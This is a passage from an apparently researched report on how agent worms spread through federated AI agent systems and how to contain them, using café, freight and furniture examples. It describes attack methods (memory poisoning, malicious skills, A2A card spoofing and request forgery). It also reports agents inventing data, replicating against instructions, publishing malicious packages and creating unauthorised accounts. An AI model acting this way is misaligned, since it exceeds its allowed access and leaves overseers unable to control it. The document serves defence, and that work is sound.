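Delegation is traceable if every agent in a chain signs a record of what it asked for and on whose authority. Investigators can then follow a harmful order back to the haulier. Zou and colleagues built a system for this on top of A2A, with shared identities, records that nobody can secretly alter, and permissions that the system can revoke during a task. They report that most of its critical security operations took less than a second in their own tests, so speed needn't be an obstacle. The system uses a blockchain, which companies that already have a contract with each other may not need. A signature shows that a company stands by its record, but the record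 may still be false.

Federation could also connect agents that run on different models. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly preferences spread between agents that were evaluating work. In fully connected groups, a measure of total influence was 1.402 when all the agents used the same model and 1.296 when they used different ones. An agent's influence on itself accounts for 1 in both figures, so mixing models reduced the influence between agents by about a quarter. This benefit is modest, and malicious instructions may spread differently from preferences.

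Diversity among agents doesn't guarantee that one will notice another's mistake. In mid-2025, in the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Four agents, including two Claude models, spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

The federation's shared systems create a new weak point. Like the agent with links to everyone, a registry or identity service that every member relies on can spread false information to all of them at once if an attacker takes it over. The federation is safer only if its operators protect that service better than the members would have protected their separate connections.

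The strongest argument for federation is probably that agents are already connecting without it. Customers send their own agents to company websites designed for people, and agents use tools from strangers. According to research from the UK's AISI, the share of tools on MCP servers that show signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If one of these tools is malicious, there may be no one with the authority to withdraw it everywhere. A federation that can identify its members and suspend an infected agent looks like an improvement over this situation.

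This comparison assumes that companies will use the federation. If the major vendors adopt incompatible standards, or if joining takes months of legal work, employees may connect their agents through a chat app instead. The companies would then be paying for a federation while still facing most of the risks it was meant to reduce.

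## The points where agent systems can be extended, and the safeguard each needs

Whether companies connect their agents through a formal federation or an improvised chat channel, anything that spreads between them enters through an extension point (also called an extension seam), which is any place where an agent system accepts new tools, instructions, agents, permissions or connections. The café chain's purchasing agent could have eight kinds of extension point. It loads tools from servers and skills from a marketplace, reads its own memory files, receives messages from the wholesaler's agent and finds sellers through a registry. It may also be able to start other agents, use the chain's credentials, and install software or spend money.

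Some of these points accept only text, but an agent worm can still pass through them and infect existing agents. Others allow a full copy, meaning a new instance that keeps working without the original, either with its own weights or through a hosted model. In the worst case, text infects an agent and makes it use its permissions to start more agents.

### Rules inside and outside the prompt

Most safeguards have a weak form and a strong one. The café chain can write "never spend more than $500 a day" in the agent's instructions, or it can get a payment card that declines charges above that limit. The written rule is weaker because the model processes it in the same stream of text as the wholesaler's messages, and a convincing message may outweigh it. The bank's computer enforces the card's limit by comparing two numbers, without processing the messages at all.

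In the AgentWorm tests, the worm succeeded in over a third of trials against the most specific written rule, while the sandbox stopped it completely. Written rules sometimes work much better, as the warning against mind viruses did, but a rule that usually works is a poor defence against repeated attacks. If a rule fails in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 messages has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

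Rules enforced outside the agent fail if the agent can change them, so a spending limit in a settings file the agent can edit is not much better than a sentence in the prompt. Code can also check only what someone can state precisely. "At most three instances" is easy to enforce, but "don't let a supplier talk you into a bad deal" probably has to stay in the prompt.

### Tool servers

An MCP server's tool descriptions and the results of every call go into the model's context. If the owner installs the server locally, its code also runs on the owner's machine. A malicious server can therefore feed instructions to the model, or bypass the model and behave like ordinary malware.

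What an agent can do with an MCP server depends on the server's tools. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of AISI tracked 177,436 public tools on 19,388 MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Tools for open-ended environments, such as a web browser or a command line, rose from 41% to 50%. These figures count installations, so they mostly show what developers were trying out. A server that looks up stock levels can do no more than pass on instructions, provided its own code isn't malicious, whereas one that offers a command line could let the agent install and start a new agent.

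The main safeguard is a list of approved servers with signed releases. The publisher signs each release with a private key, and the harness checks the signature with the matching public key before loading anything. If someone alters the release after the review, the check fails. The harness also has to check for revocations, notices that a release or key is no longer good, because a bad release still passes the signature check.

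A signature doesn't show that a tool is harmless. If Claude Mythos 5 had signed the malicious package it published during a misconfigured test, the signature would only have confirmed the package's source. A list of approved packages could have kept it off the systems that installed it.

Somebody has to review the tools on the list, and automated scans produce far more alarms than anyone can check. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the software company Island had at least one finding in 49% of 33,563 server builds, but the findings were not confirmed vulnerabilities. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities across about 19,000 servers, and a second pass reduced that to just over 15,000. A different model then reviewed a random 2,287 of those and upheld only 438, or 19%, which people checked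 by hand.

A few servers account for most use. In one of the two package directories that Stein tracked, 13 servers had 79% of the downloads, although the concentration was lower in the other. A company that carefully reviewed a few dozen servers could probably meet most of its staff's needs. People who need an unusual tool will have to wait for a review, and some will install it anyway unless the harness blocks them.

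### AI-written tool servers

AISI's finding about AI authorship comes from the same study. Stein searched each server's development history for traces of AI coding agents, such as a co-author line that the agent adds automatically or a settings file for the agent. He counted a server as AI-assisted if at least one trace appeared within a month of the project's creation. By this measure, AI agents helped with 6% of the servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. Across the whole collection, Stein found traces on 28% of servers, which held 36% of the tools.

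The true share is probably higher, because code that someone pastes from a chatbot leaves no trace. As a check, Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the documentation of 197 projects. It flagged 85 of them, and the trace method had caught only 24 of those. The two methods measure different things, since a person can write the code and have an AI write the documentation.

The increase may also overstate how much behaviour changed. Some developers who pasted code from chatbots in early 2025 had presumably moved by 2026 to coding agents that label their work. That would raise the measured share even if AI wrote no more of the code than before.

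The finding does imply that the supply of tools depends less and less on how fast people can program. The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, too fast for people to review every tool by hand.

A trace of AI authorship doesn't imply that an agent decided to make a tool for itself, because it is just as likely that a person asked for the server, specified what it should do and tested it. The study also doesn't show that AI-written servers are less secure, or that any of them helped an agent to spread. Stein warns that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own as they need them. For the same reason, a harness should check tools the agent has just written as strictly as tools from a stranger.

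### Skill and plugin marketplaces

Skills were AgentWorm's most successful route. Separating data from instructions doesn't protect against malicious skills, because the owner wanted the skill's instructions. A text-only skill can spread only instructions, but one with scripts that can run commands could set up a full copy.

Malicious skills seem to be rare. SpiderRating's *State of MCP Security 2026* (2026) covers 10,198 OpenClaw skills and lists 42 (0.4%) as confirmed malicious, after an initial 552 flags. At that rate, someone who installed 20 skills at random would have about an 8% chance of installing at least one malicious skill. This estimate is rough because it relies on one ratings site and people don't choose skills at random.

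A sensible rule lets the agent suggest a skill but allows only the owner to install it, from a marketplace that verifies publishers and signs releases. The harness should enforce this by denying the agent write access to the skills folder. Scanning helps too, but adapted versions of AgentWorm often got past the scanner in Hermes Agent.

Removing a malicious skill from the marketplace prevents new installations but leaves it on every machine that already has it. The harness therefore needs to check a revocation list each time it loads a skill. This lets the marketplace's operator disable parts of other people's agents, which some owners won't like. Safeguards on skills also prevent an agent from installing what it needs for an unfamiliar job overnight, and require hobbyists who publish useful skills to prove who they are.

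### Memory and start-up instruction files

The agent usually writes these files itself, after reading something elsewhere. Here, a worm spreads only as instructions. Leaving the files open lets those instructions survive a restart, but doesn't give the worm a way into a new agent.

Zha and Wang found 31 vulnerable places in three frameworks. In 26 of them, the framework inserts stored text where the user's request normally goes, and in the other five it inserts the text among the developer's standing instructions. Models complied more often with text in the user's position, though the paper describes the two rates only as "high" and "lower". An owner who protects only the most obvious files, those that set the agent's personality and rules, may therefore leave the task lists exposed, even though planted text works best there.

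Zha and Wang recommend sealing files that don't need to change while the agent is running, so that it can read but not write to them. For memory that has to change, they recommend keeping free-form summaries out of the trusted part. The purchasing agent could save "supplier 14, delivery day Friday" in fixed fields, but not a paragraph of advice. Summarising text before saving it is no substitute, because Zha and Wang also built a system that optimised worm texts to survive summarising and paraphrasing.

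Some files, such as the agent's working rules, change occasionally and can't fit into fixed fields. The harness can hold each proposed change to these files until a person approves it, and show that person the old text, the new text and the message that led to the change. The evidence that this would work is indirect. AgentWorm's sandbox stopped the worm by discarding every change, so an owner who rejected every malicious change would also stop it, and could keep the useful changes.

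Real owners would do worse than that, because an owner whose agent proposes 40 edits a day will soon approve them without reading. Reid and colleagues list this among the dangers of multi-agent systems, where oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. It is therefore best to require approval only for edits to the few files that contain standing orders.

### Messages and files from other agents

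Agent worms spread mainly through messages, but an agent that accepts no messages is useless to its partners. The purchasing agent needs to learn the price of coffee from the wholesaler's message without following any instructions it contains.

Telling the model to treat outside content as data hardly helped in the AgentWorm tests. Real separation means keeping outside text away from any model that has tools. The wholesaler's agent could send the price, quantity and date as separate fields, and ordinary code could reject a price that isn't a number. If the message is free text, a model with no tools or memory can read it and fill in the same fields. A malicious message might still make that model report a wrong price, but it couldn't make the purchasing agent forward the message to anyone.

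This works well for routine orders but badly for conversation. If the wholesaler has run out of Ethiopian coffee and wants to offer Kenyan instead, the form may have no field for that.

Zha and Wang's defence relies on origin tracking, which is more flexible. The harness labels each piece of text with its source, and whatever the model writes gets the least trusted label of anything it has read. Suppose the agent reads an email from the haulier on Tuesday and saves a note about delivery times. The note inherits the email's label. When the agent reads the note on Wednesday, the harness either blocks payments for that session or asks the owner to approve each one.

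The labels spread too. After a few weeks, most of the agent's notes will derive partly from outside text, and an agent that loses its powers whenever it consults its notes isn't much use. Fixed fields and human approval can clear a label, but both take work. Labels are also hard to carry across company boundaries. Unless the café chain trusts the wholesaler's harness, it can't rely on the wholesaler's labels and has to treat all incoming text as untrusted.

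### Attack tests on A2A

The most systematic test of the connections between agents is *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Duke University and three other universities. It used demonstration software from the A2A project, in which a host agent receives a user's request and passes it to three remote agents. All four agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers set up versions for travel, healthcare and finance, and tried six attacks on each. They then repeated four of the attacks with Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a filter that screens messages between the user and the system.

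| Attack | Weakness | Success | Success with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent card spoofing | The client can't tell a genuine card from near-copies | 82–83% | No test |
| Capability cloaking | Nothing compares what an agent does with what its card lists | 100% | No test |
| Half-open task flooding | Tasks that wait for more input can pile up without limit | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Agents can pass work back and forth without end | 100% | 66–73% |
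| Agent-side request forgery | A remote agent opens a link to its own internal systems and returns the contents | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | The host passes on a file with active content | 100% | 91–94% |

These attacks can help agents spread by giving an attacker's agent a trusted place in the network, though none of them makes an agent copy itself. Request forgery comes closest to enabling a full copy, since the internal data could include credentials.

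The 100% success rates partly reflect how little the demonstration software checks. Li and colleagues counted capability cloaking as successful if the system didn't detect the dishonest agent, and the software apparently had no check for one. Scores on ordinary tasks are more informative. They fell when such an agent was present, for example from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare. Li and colleagues counted script injection as successful when the marked file reached the client, whether or not a script ran in a browser.

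The weaknesses also exist outside A2A. The researchers could adapt only three of the six attacks to LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, but those three worked every time. All six succeeded at least 98% of the time on another protocol for connecting agents.

The filter's poor results show that a safeguard outside the agent isn't enough if it relies on guesses about which messages are malicious. The filter did best against request forgery, where a link to an internal address is easy to recognise. Li and colleagues also recommend stricter instructions in the host agent's prompt, but give no figures for how well these work.

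### Registries and agent cards

A client agent reads the descriptions in an agent card, so a card can carry malicious instructions. The card also specifies where the client should send its work, which may include confidential data. One malicious card in a popular registry could reach every agent that searches for the kind of service it advertises, though a card by itself can spread only instructions.

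The spoofing rates in A2ASecBench are close to what random choice would produce. When the model had to pick the one genuine card from about ten, it picked a fake about 82% of the time, compared with about 90% for random choice. In a separate test with three, five and seven fakes, the failure rates were 76%, 87% and 95%, compared with 75%, 83% and 88% for random choice. These results aren't surprising when two cards differ only in something like a version number. None of the test cards had a signature, which might have identified the genuine one.

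Later versions of A2A have improved this. Version 1.0 appeared in early 2026, and Microsoft (2026) calls it the first stable, production-ready version. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 0.3 added a place for signatures in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified how to create and check them. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, in which the same content always produces the same bytes, and signs it. The client converts the card it receives in the same way and checks the signature. The check fails if even one character has changed. *Card signing*, from the documentation for the open-source agent framework AG2, adds that the signature can still be checked after a card has passed through a registry.

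Signing is still optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that publishers *may* sign their cards and clients *should* verify them. Ghumare stresses that a valid signature proves only that nobody has altered the card, so the client must separately decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. An attacker can sign a lookalike card with their own key, so the café chain needs its own list of accepted keys and a way to remove one when a partner's key is stolen. A2A has no standard registry to maintain such a list for everyone. However, a short list shuts out a cheaper supplier that nobody has vetted yet.

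Version 1.0 offers less protection against the other attacks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, points out that A2A doesn't describe what a partner's agent does internally, so capability cloaking remains possible. Ghumare's guide describes no new limits on loops or waiting tasks, which operators have to set themselves. The benchmark's cards used the older format, so its success rates don't show how well a version 1.0 system that checks every signature would do.

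### Creation of new agents

Many harnesses let an agent start sub-agents to work on parts of a job in parallel. Each sub-agent is a new instance, so this extension point allows a full copy by design. As long as the copies run on the owner's machines and accounts, the owner can still delete them all, but has to find them first.

A fixed budget shared by an agent and all its descendants works better than a separate limit on each agent, which doesn't cap the total. If every agent may start three others, a single agent can have 363 descendants after five generations without any agent breaking the rule. With a shared budget, an agent that has *B* units and gives *b* to a new agent keeps *B* − *b*, so the total never grows. If the original agent has 20 units and every running agent needs at least one, there can never be more than 20 agents at a time, however they divide the units. A program outside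 the agents has to track the budgets.

New agents should also have no more permissions than their parent, and should run under a time limit that the parent can't extend. A sub-agent would then stop after, say, an hour unless the supervising program extended the limit. This would stop sub-agents that keep running after someone has stopped their parent.

The evidence for budgets is indirect. In the *Agent Matrix* load test, some agents replicated even though their instructions forbade it. Kubernetes can itself enforce a quota of three instances and block a fourth, whatever the agent's reason for requesting it. But a service that needs five instances will then slow down until a person raises the limit.

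### Credentials and delegated authority

A credential lets its holder act in the owner's name from anywhere. If the purchasing agent has a permanent key to the chain's cloud account, a copy of the agent on another machine can use the same key, and so can any other agent that tricks the purchasing agent into revealing it. A credential for hosting or for a model company's service can support a full copy of the agent, but one that only allows reading stock levels can't.

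Credentials should be narrow and short-lived. A narrow credential might allow orders from a single wholesaler up to $2,000. A 90-day credential stolen at a random moment remains useful for 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. But a short lifetime doesn't help if the thief can also request the next credential, so the service that issues them should check that the request comes from the original machine.

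Delegation between companies needs extra care because credentials may pass through several agents. Suppose the haulier's agent needs proof that the café chain has authorised a delivery. If the proof travels back through the wholesaler's agent, that agent can read and possibly reuse it. A2A version 1.0 has a state in which a task waits for authorisation, and Ghumare explains that the credential should then go directly to the agent that asked for it. Entering the state doesn't authorise anything, and a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages about the same task.

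The Hugging Face attack gives some evidence that revocation works, since some agents waited when the company cancelled their credentials. But cancelling only the original login to OpenAI's package store would have left in place the administrator accounts that agents had created there, so an agent's credentials should not include the right to create new credentials.

Short-lived credentials make long jobs less reliable. A negotiation that runs over a weekend may stop on Saturday because nobody is there to renew the agent's authority. But the renewal would also let the buyer's system detect any cut to the agent's spending limit since Friday.

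### Installing software, renting servers and spending money

An agent with these permissions can turn a passage of text into a new running agent, possibly under an account its owner doesn't know about, so this extension point permits more spread than any other.

Tools for spending money are becoming common. Stein counted 47 public MCP servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Removing these tools isn't enough, because an agent with a web browser and a saved payment card can rent a server through the same website a person would use. Stein notes that general-purpose tools like browsers are harder to govern, since the same tool can download a necessary file or malware.

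Limits therefore need to apply where the money or software comes from. The bank can restrict a card to named sellers and a daily total. The company can block the agent's network access to hosting providers the company doesn't use, and let the agent install only reviewed packages from an internal store. Agents must not be able to write to that store, because OpenAI's agents used a shared one as a message board. Opening a new hosting account should require a person's approval, because it is rare and has lasting effects.

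AgentWorm provides the best evidence for this kind of limit. Restricting shell commands prevented the harmful task, but most agents still passed the worm's text on. Closing this extension point can prevent full copies without stopping the spread of instructions through messages.

The burden is greatest for coding agents, which install packages all day. They can work on a machine that holds no valuable credentials and that the owner wipes after each job. For most other agents, asking a person before an unusual purchase is a small burden. Many organisations already accept much more frequent interruptions. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents limited their autonomy, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

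### Which points to close first

The ranking below is a judgement, because no experiment has compared all eight points. Points that allow a full copy of an agent beyond the owner's control rank highest, and those that allow only instructions to spread rank lowest.

| Rank | Extension point | What can spread if it is open | Main safeguard | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Installing software, renting servers, spending money | Full copies on machines the owner doesn't control | Limits at the bank, network and software store, with approval for new accounts | Slower purchases and awkward coding work |
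| 2 | Credentials and delegated authority | Full copies, if the credentials cover hosting or a model | Narrow, short-lived credentials tied to one machine | Long jobs stop when authority expires |
| 3 | Creation of new agents | Full copies, usually on the owner's own systems | A fixed budget for the whole family of agents | Slow service at busy times |
| 4 | Skill and plugin marketplaces | Instructions, and full copies if scripts can run commands | Installation by the owner only, signed releases and revocation | The agent can't equip itself for new jobs |
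| 5 | Tool servers | Instructions, and full copies if the server runs code or offers a command line | A reviewed list of signed servers, with revocation | Unusual tools have to wait for review |
| 6 | Messages and files from other agents | Instructions only | Fixed fields, origin tracking and reduced powers after reading outside text | Less flexible conversation and more approvals |
| 7 | Memory and start-up instruction files | Instructions only, but they survive restarts | Sealed files and human approval for changes | The agent learns more slowly |
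| 8 | Registries and agent cards | Instructions only, plus work sent to the wrong agent | Signed cards and a list of accepted keys | New partners are harder to add |

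## How to limit a federation as a whole

Two companies can put a good safeguard on every extension point and still have no agreement about a job that their agents pass to a third company. A federation's members also have to decide together who may join, what may pass between them, how far a request may travel, who can stop it and who is responsible for the result.

### A closed list and four kinds of request

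Suppose a furniture retailer wants its order agent to book deliveries with a freight company's booking agent. The federation starts with the two companies as members, and a third can join only if both agree. All traffic between them passes through gateways, programs that check and record each message before forwarding it. Each company runs its own gateway, so an intruder who takes over one still has to get past the other.

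The gateways accept four kinds of request: get a quote, book, track and cancel. Each has fixed fields, such as weight, postcode, date and highest price. These requests cover most deliveries and leave a worm almost nowhere to put its text. Adding even one field for "notes to the driver" would give the worm a place to put instructions, since an agent may follow any text it reads.

Fixed fields don't guarantee that both companies mean the same thing. Reid and colleagues warn that words like "deadline" and "authorised" can mean different things on each side, and that neither agent will notice. The retailer might take "delivered" to mean "in the customer's living room", while the freight company means "at the local depot". The agreement should define such words before the agents use them.

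Government agencies also advise organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before they expand AI agents' autonomy, according to TechInformed. The advice is part of joint guidance on adopting agents that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), released in May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

### What each addition gains and opens

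The companies will soon want **free text**, because deliveries go wrong in ways that a form doesn't cover. If a sofa is too wide for the lift, two agents that can discuss the problem might solve it in a minute, whereas two employees would have to sort out a rejected form on Monday morning. But a worm's text can then pass between the companies in either direction, unless a model without tools reads each message first.

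**Onward delegation** would let the freight company pass bookings to smaller hauliers in December, when it runs out of trucks. Agents that the retailer has never vetted would then act on its authority. Delegation is much riskier when combined with free text, because a worm could travel from the retailer through the freight company to every haulier. The companies can avoid most of this risk by allowing only fixed-field requests to be passed on.

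With **shared tools**, such as a common route planner, both agents would quote the same arrival time and the companies would have fewer disputes. But anyone who compromised the planner could send instructions to every agent that used it. The gateways might not flag these instructions, since they would come from a tool that both companies trust.

**Open discovery** lets the booking agent search a public registry when all the known hauliers are full. It might find a cheaper one, but the hauliers in the registry have signed no agreement, and nobody in the federation can order their agents to stop. One owner can also register under several names and use each to vouch for the others.

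Reid and colleagues describe locking down an agent's scope as one way to deal with strangers. The company gives the agent few tools, a narrow goal and a standard procedure, so that even a completely deceived agent can do little harm. The freight company could use a separate agent that collects quotes from unknown hauliers but can't book, and have a person sign up the best one. They think this suits simple tasks that need a little more flexibility than ordinary software offers, and they acknowledge that such an agent is much less general-purpose. The alternative is an agent with broad powers that relies on voluntary identity and reputation schemes. They describe those schemes as largely immature, so locking down the agent seems the better choice for most companies in 2026.

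### How far a request can travel

Once the freight company is allowed to use hauliers, the retailer needs a limit on how many times a job can be passed on. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising agents, defines this limit as a number *K*. At *K* = 0 the agent that receives a task can't pass it on, and at *K* = 1 it can do so once.

Delegated tasks multiply in the same way as sub-agents. If each agent may pass a task to three others, *h* hops reach at most

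1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3*ʰ* = (3*ʰ*⁺¹ − 1)/2

agents, including the first. Two hops reach at most 13 and five hops reach at most 364, so three extra hops multiply the reach by 28. The number of recipients matters just as much. If each agent may pass the task to ten others, two hops already reach up to 111 agents.

Internet telephony shows what can happen when a system limits hops but not recipients. The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up calls, lets a server forward one call request to several addresses and recommends a limit of 70 hops. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes how two servers that each forward requests to two addresses on the other could turn one request into about 2⁷¹, or more than two billion trillion. Engineers saw this kind of amplification at a test event.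 The servers there allowed at most 20 hops, but the flood would still have lasted almost ten days.

Their solution was a breadth budget. Each request starts with a budget, normally 60, and a server that forwards the request to two places divides the budget between them. This limits how many branches can be active at once but not the total over time, because the budget from a finished branch becomes available again. Sparks and colleagues considered limiting the total as well, but rejected the idea because they expected it to break existing telephone systems. A new federation has no existing traffic to break, so it can limit the total from the start. If the retailer allows 12 agents per booking, a booking can never reach 364 agents, however many hops it makes.

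The gateway has to enforce both numbers, because an infected agent could report that a task on its fifth hop was on its first. When a task arrives, the gateway can record how many hops it has left, using an identifier that the agent can't change. The gateway then assigns a lower number to any request the agent sends while working on the task, and blocks the request if no hops are left.

The gateways count only what passes through them. If the freight company's booking agent shares a task with 30 colleagues, the retailer's gateway counts only one hop, so the freight company's own software has to continue the count. SIP had a similar weakness. A call that passed into the ordinary telephone network and back could lose its history, and then neither the hop limit nor the breadth budget could contain it. An agent that forwards a booking by email creates the same gap.

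A hop limit is also less effective against worms than one would expect from the numbers. An agent can save a worm's text and include it days later in a new task, which starts with a full allowance of hops. To stop this, the harness has to track where stored text came from.

### Less authority at every hop

An agent at the end of a short chain can still do a lot of damage if it has the retailer's full authority. Suppose the retailer lets the freight company arrange one delivery by Friday for up to $400. The freight company needs to give a haulier only the right to collect that order on Thursday for $250, and the haulier needs to give the warehouse only the right to open a loading dock for an hour.

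Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns this into a rule that software outside the agents can enforce. An authority *S* has four parts: the resources *R* that an agent may use, the actions *A* that it may take, the classes of data *D* that it may see, and the combinations of actions *X* that it may never perform together. When an agent with authority *S*₁ delegates to one whose role permits *S*₂, the second agent receives

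(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

A federation of two agent systems gets only the permissions that both systems have, and it inherits every prohibition that applies to either. Prohibitions on combinations of permissions matter because two permissions that are harmless separately can together allow a leak. For example, a haulier's agent might need to read a customer's address and to email outside mechanics, but it never needs to do both for the same delivery.

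Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can do never increases from one hop to the next, provided each agent also inherits the record of what the chain has already spent. The proof covers only one chain at a time, so three hauliers with the full $400 each could still spend $1,200 between them. Like sub-agents, they need to share one budget.

To test the enforcement without relying on a model's good judgement, Muruaga inserted harmful actions directly after the first legitimate one. In a standard set of agent tasks, the rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero, but agents completed 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points less of their ordinary work, depending on the setting. Muruaga designed the system, and the results mostly measure misuse of tools. The evidence on delegation consists of 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops. The design also assumes that attackers can't take over the enforcement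 software, which is a bigger assumption in a federation, where each company runs its own.

A gateway also needs a way to check authority that has passed through several companies. In *AgentCap*, a November 2026 design for authorising agents, each agent signs the permissions it delegates. When the haulier's agent asks the warehouse to open a dock, the gateway would trace the permissions back from the haulier through the freight company to the retailer. It would reject the request if any signature failed, if any agent had passed on more authority than it received, or if anyone had since revoked a permission.

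*CAPMAS* (2026) proposes tokens that an agent can narrow without contacting the issuer, because a central service that approves every delegation could become a bottleneck. This is faster, but the retailer may not know who holds parts of its authority, so the gateways should log each delegation so that it can be traced later. A review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), found that early proposals agree on recording the delegation chain and reducing authority at each hop, but it describes this as an intuition shared by a few sources, not a settled consensus.

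### What the agreement settles and what the software enforces

Reid and colleagues divide a federation's common controls into an agreement layer, which binds the companies, and an infrastructure layer, which handles the traffic between their agents. A contract can't physically stop an agent, and an agent may break a promise that its owner fully intended to keep. Software can block a message, but it can't decide who pays for a lost sofa. The table applies their main controls to the furniture case, with the limits on delegation and the rules for stopping and restarting added:

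| Question | Agreement | Infrastructure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may join? | Conditions for members and joint tests | Agent identities tied to an accountable company |
| What may cross? | Shared definitions of important terms | Fixed message formats, monitored channels and labels for the source of text |
| How far may a request travel? | Maximum hops, agents and spending per job | Gateways that keep the count and reduce authority |
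| Who can stop it? | A joint response plan, and protection for a member that stops the link in good faith | Automatic pauses and a separate channel for stop orders |
| Who answers for it? | Standards of conduct, liability, incident reports and dispute resolution | Signed records in a log that nobody can secretly alter |

Many of these controls work best in pairs. For example, the agreement might allow either company to cancel a booking over $1,000 within two hours. The software would have both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format and hold the booking until the two hours were up. Without the delay, the truck might leave before anyone read the confirmation, and the retailer would have to use the dispute process, which is slower because it depends on people. However, the delay would make same-day delivery of expensive furniture harder.

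### Shutting down both sides

Suppose the retailer's order agent reads a message from the freight company and books 50 trucks to an address nobody recognises. The retailer discovers this one night, and an engineer switches the agent off. The freight company's agents carry on with the bookings they have accepted, and some hauliers are already on the road. The message also remains in the freight company's files, so it may arrive again when the retailer restarts its agent in the morning.

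In the SIP test, several servers also restarted during the flood and then rejoined it. Sparks and colleagues concluded that stopping such an attack on the internet might require all the affected operators to coordinate. The worm that Guan and colleagues built is also designed so that surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines.

A joint shutdown therefore has to cover both companies and their subcontractors:

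1. **Cut the links.** The gateways stop all ordinary traffic but keep a separate channel for stop orders. If the retailer simply disconnected, it would lose its means of cancelling the 50 bookings.
2. **Freeze new agents.** Neither company's agents can start others until the investigation ends. Agents that are already running pass the stop order to any sub-agents, and a time limit ends those it doesn't reach.
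3. **Revoke credentials.** Each company cancels what it issued, and the gateways reject any chain of authority that includes a cancelled credential. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that credentials with short lifetimes limit the losses when revocation is late.
4. **Trace copies.** The companies combine their logs to find every agent that received the message, every file that contains it and every new account that an agent opened.
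5. **Restore clean state.** They rebuild the affected agents from backups made before the message arrived. Last night's backup is no use if the message is a week old.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that responders can stop an attack chain by isolating machines, revoking credentials, rebuilding stored state and restoring protected backups, even if nobody fully understands what triggers it. The scenario is hypothetical, but the argument makes sense because none of these steps depends on what the malicious text contains.

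The Hugging Face attack shows how badly a joint response can go without a shared procedure. Software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, to ask whether OpenAI was affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials that it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials belonging to other third parties, so a shutdown limited to the two companies would have missed some access.

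The furniture companies should let either member stop the link alone but require both to agree before it restarts. A mistaken stop would delay deliveries by perhaps a day, while a premature restart could bring the infection back. *Overlaying Governance* describes permissions that are valid only when several parties approve them, and the gateways could use the same mechanism for restarts. The agreement should also protect stops made in good faith, because a manager who expects a penalty claim for every late delivery will hesitate to stop the link.

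### What a joint drill should measure

A response plan that nobody has tried probably won't work at three in the morning. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests with a deliberately compromised agent, because tests on single agents can't reliably show how an attack spreads between them. The furniture companies could run one on copies of their systems, using a harmless marker in place of malicious text, and measure three things:

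- **Time to detect** runs from the marker's arrival until someone in each company recognises the problem and has the authority to act on it.
- **Time to isolate** runs from that point until the last affected agent stops, including any that belong to hauliers.
- **Agents reached** is the number that received, stored or forwarded the marker. The testers should check the machines directly, since an infected agent's own report is unreliable.

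An automatic alert shouldn't count as detection. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the test continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The first two measurements largely determine the third. If the number of affected agents doubles every hour, a federation that takes four hours to detect the marker and two to isolate it will end up with 64 affected agents. Halving the detection time reduces this to 16. A drill can therefore show whether the companies should spend money on better monitoring or on a faster shutdown. It can also show that they aren't ready to open the federation further to free text, if they can't find every agent that received a marker in a fixed-field request.

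### Do tight limits drive people to less governed systems?

An employee who needs a truck today won't wait three weeks for a new haulier to join the federation, and may instead use a chat app with no gateway, hop limit or shared log.

Limits do have drawbacks that might drive people away. Muruaga's agents did less useful work under enforcement, and Sparks and colleagues rejected a lower hop limit partly because existing telephone systems might have stopped working. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour that they can't predict. But none of this shows how many people switch to a less governed system. Some may go back to the telephone instead, which is slower but avoids the risk of spreading worms.

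Suppose that the limits reduce the risk per task by 80%, and that a task outside the federation carries five times the risk it would have inside without limits. If a share *x* of tasks moves outside, the average risk relative to a federation without limits is 0.2(1 − *x*) + 5*x*. With these made-up numbers, the limits reduce the average risk as long as fewer than one task in six moves outside. If a quarter of the tasks move, the average risk is 1.4 times what it would be without limits.

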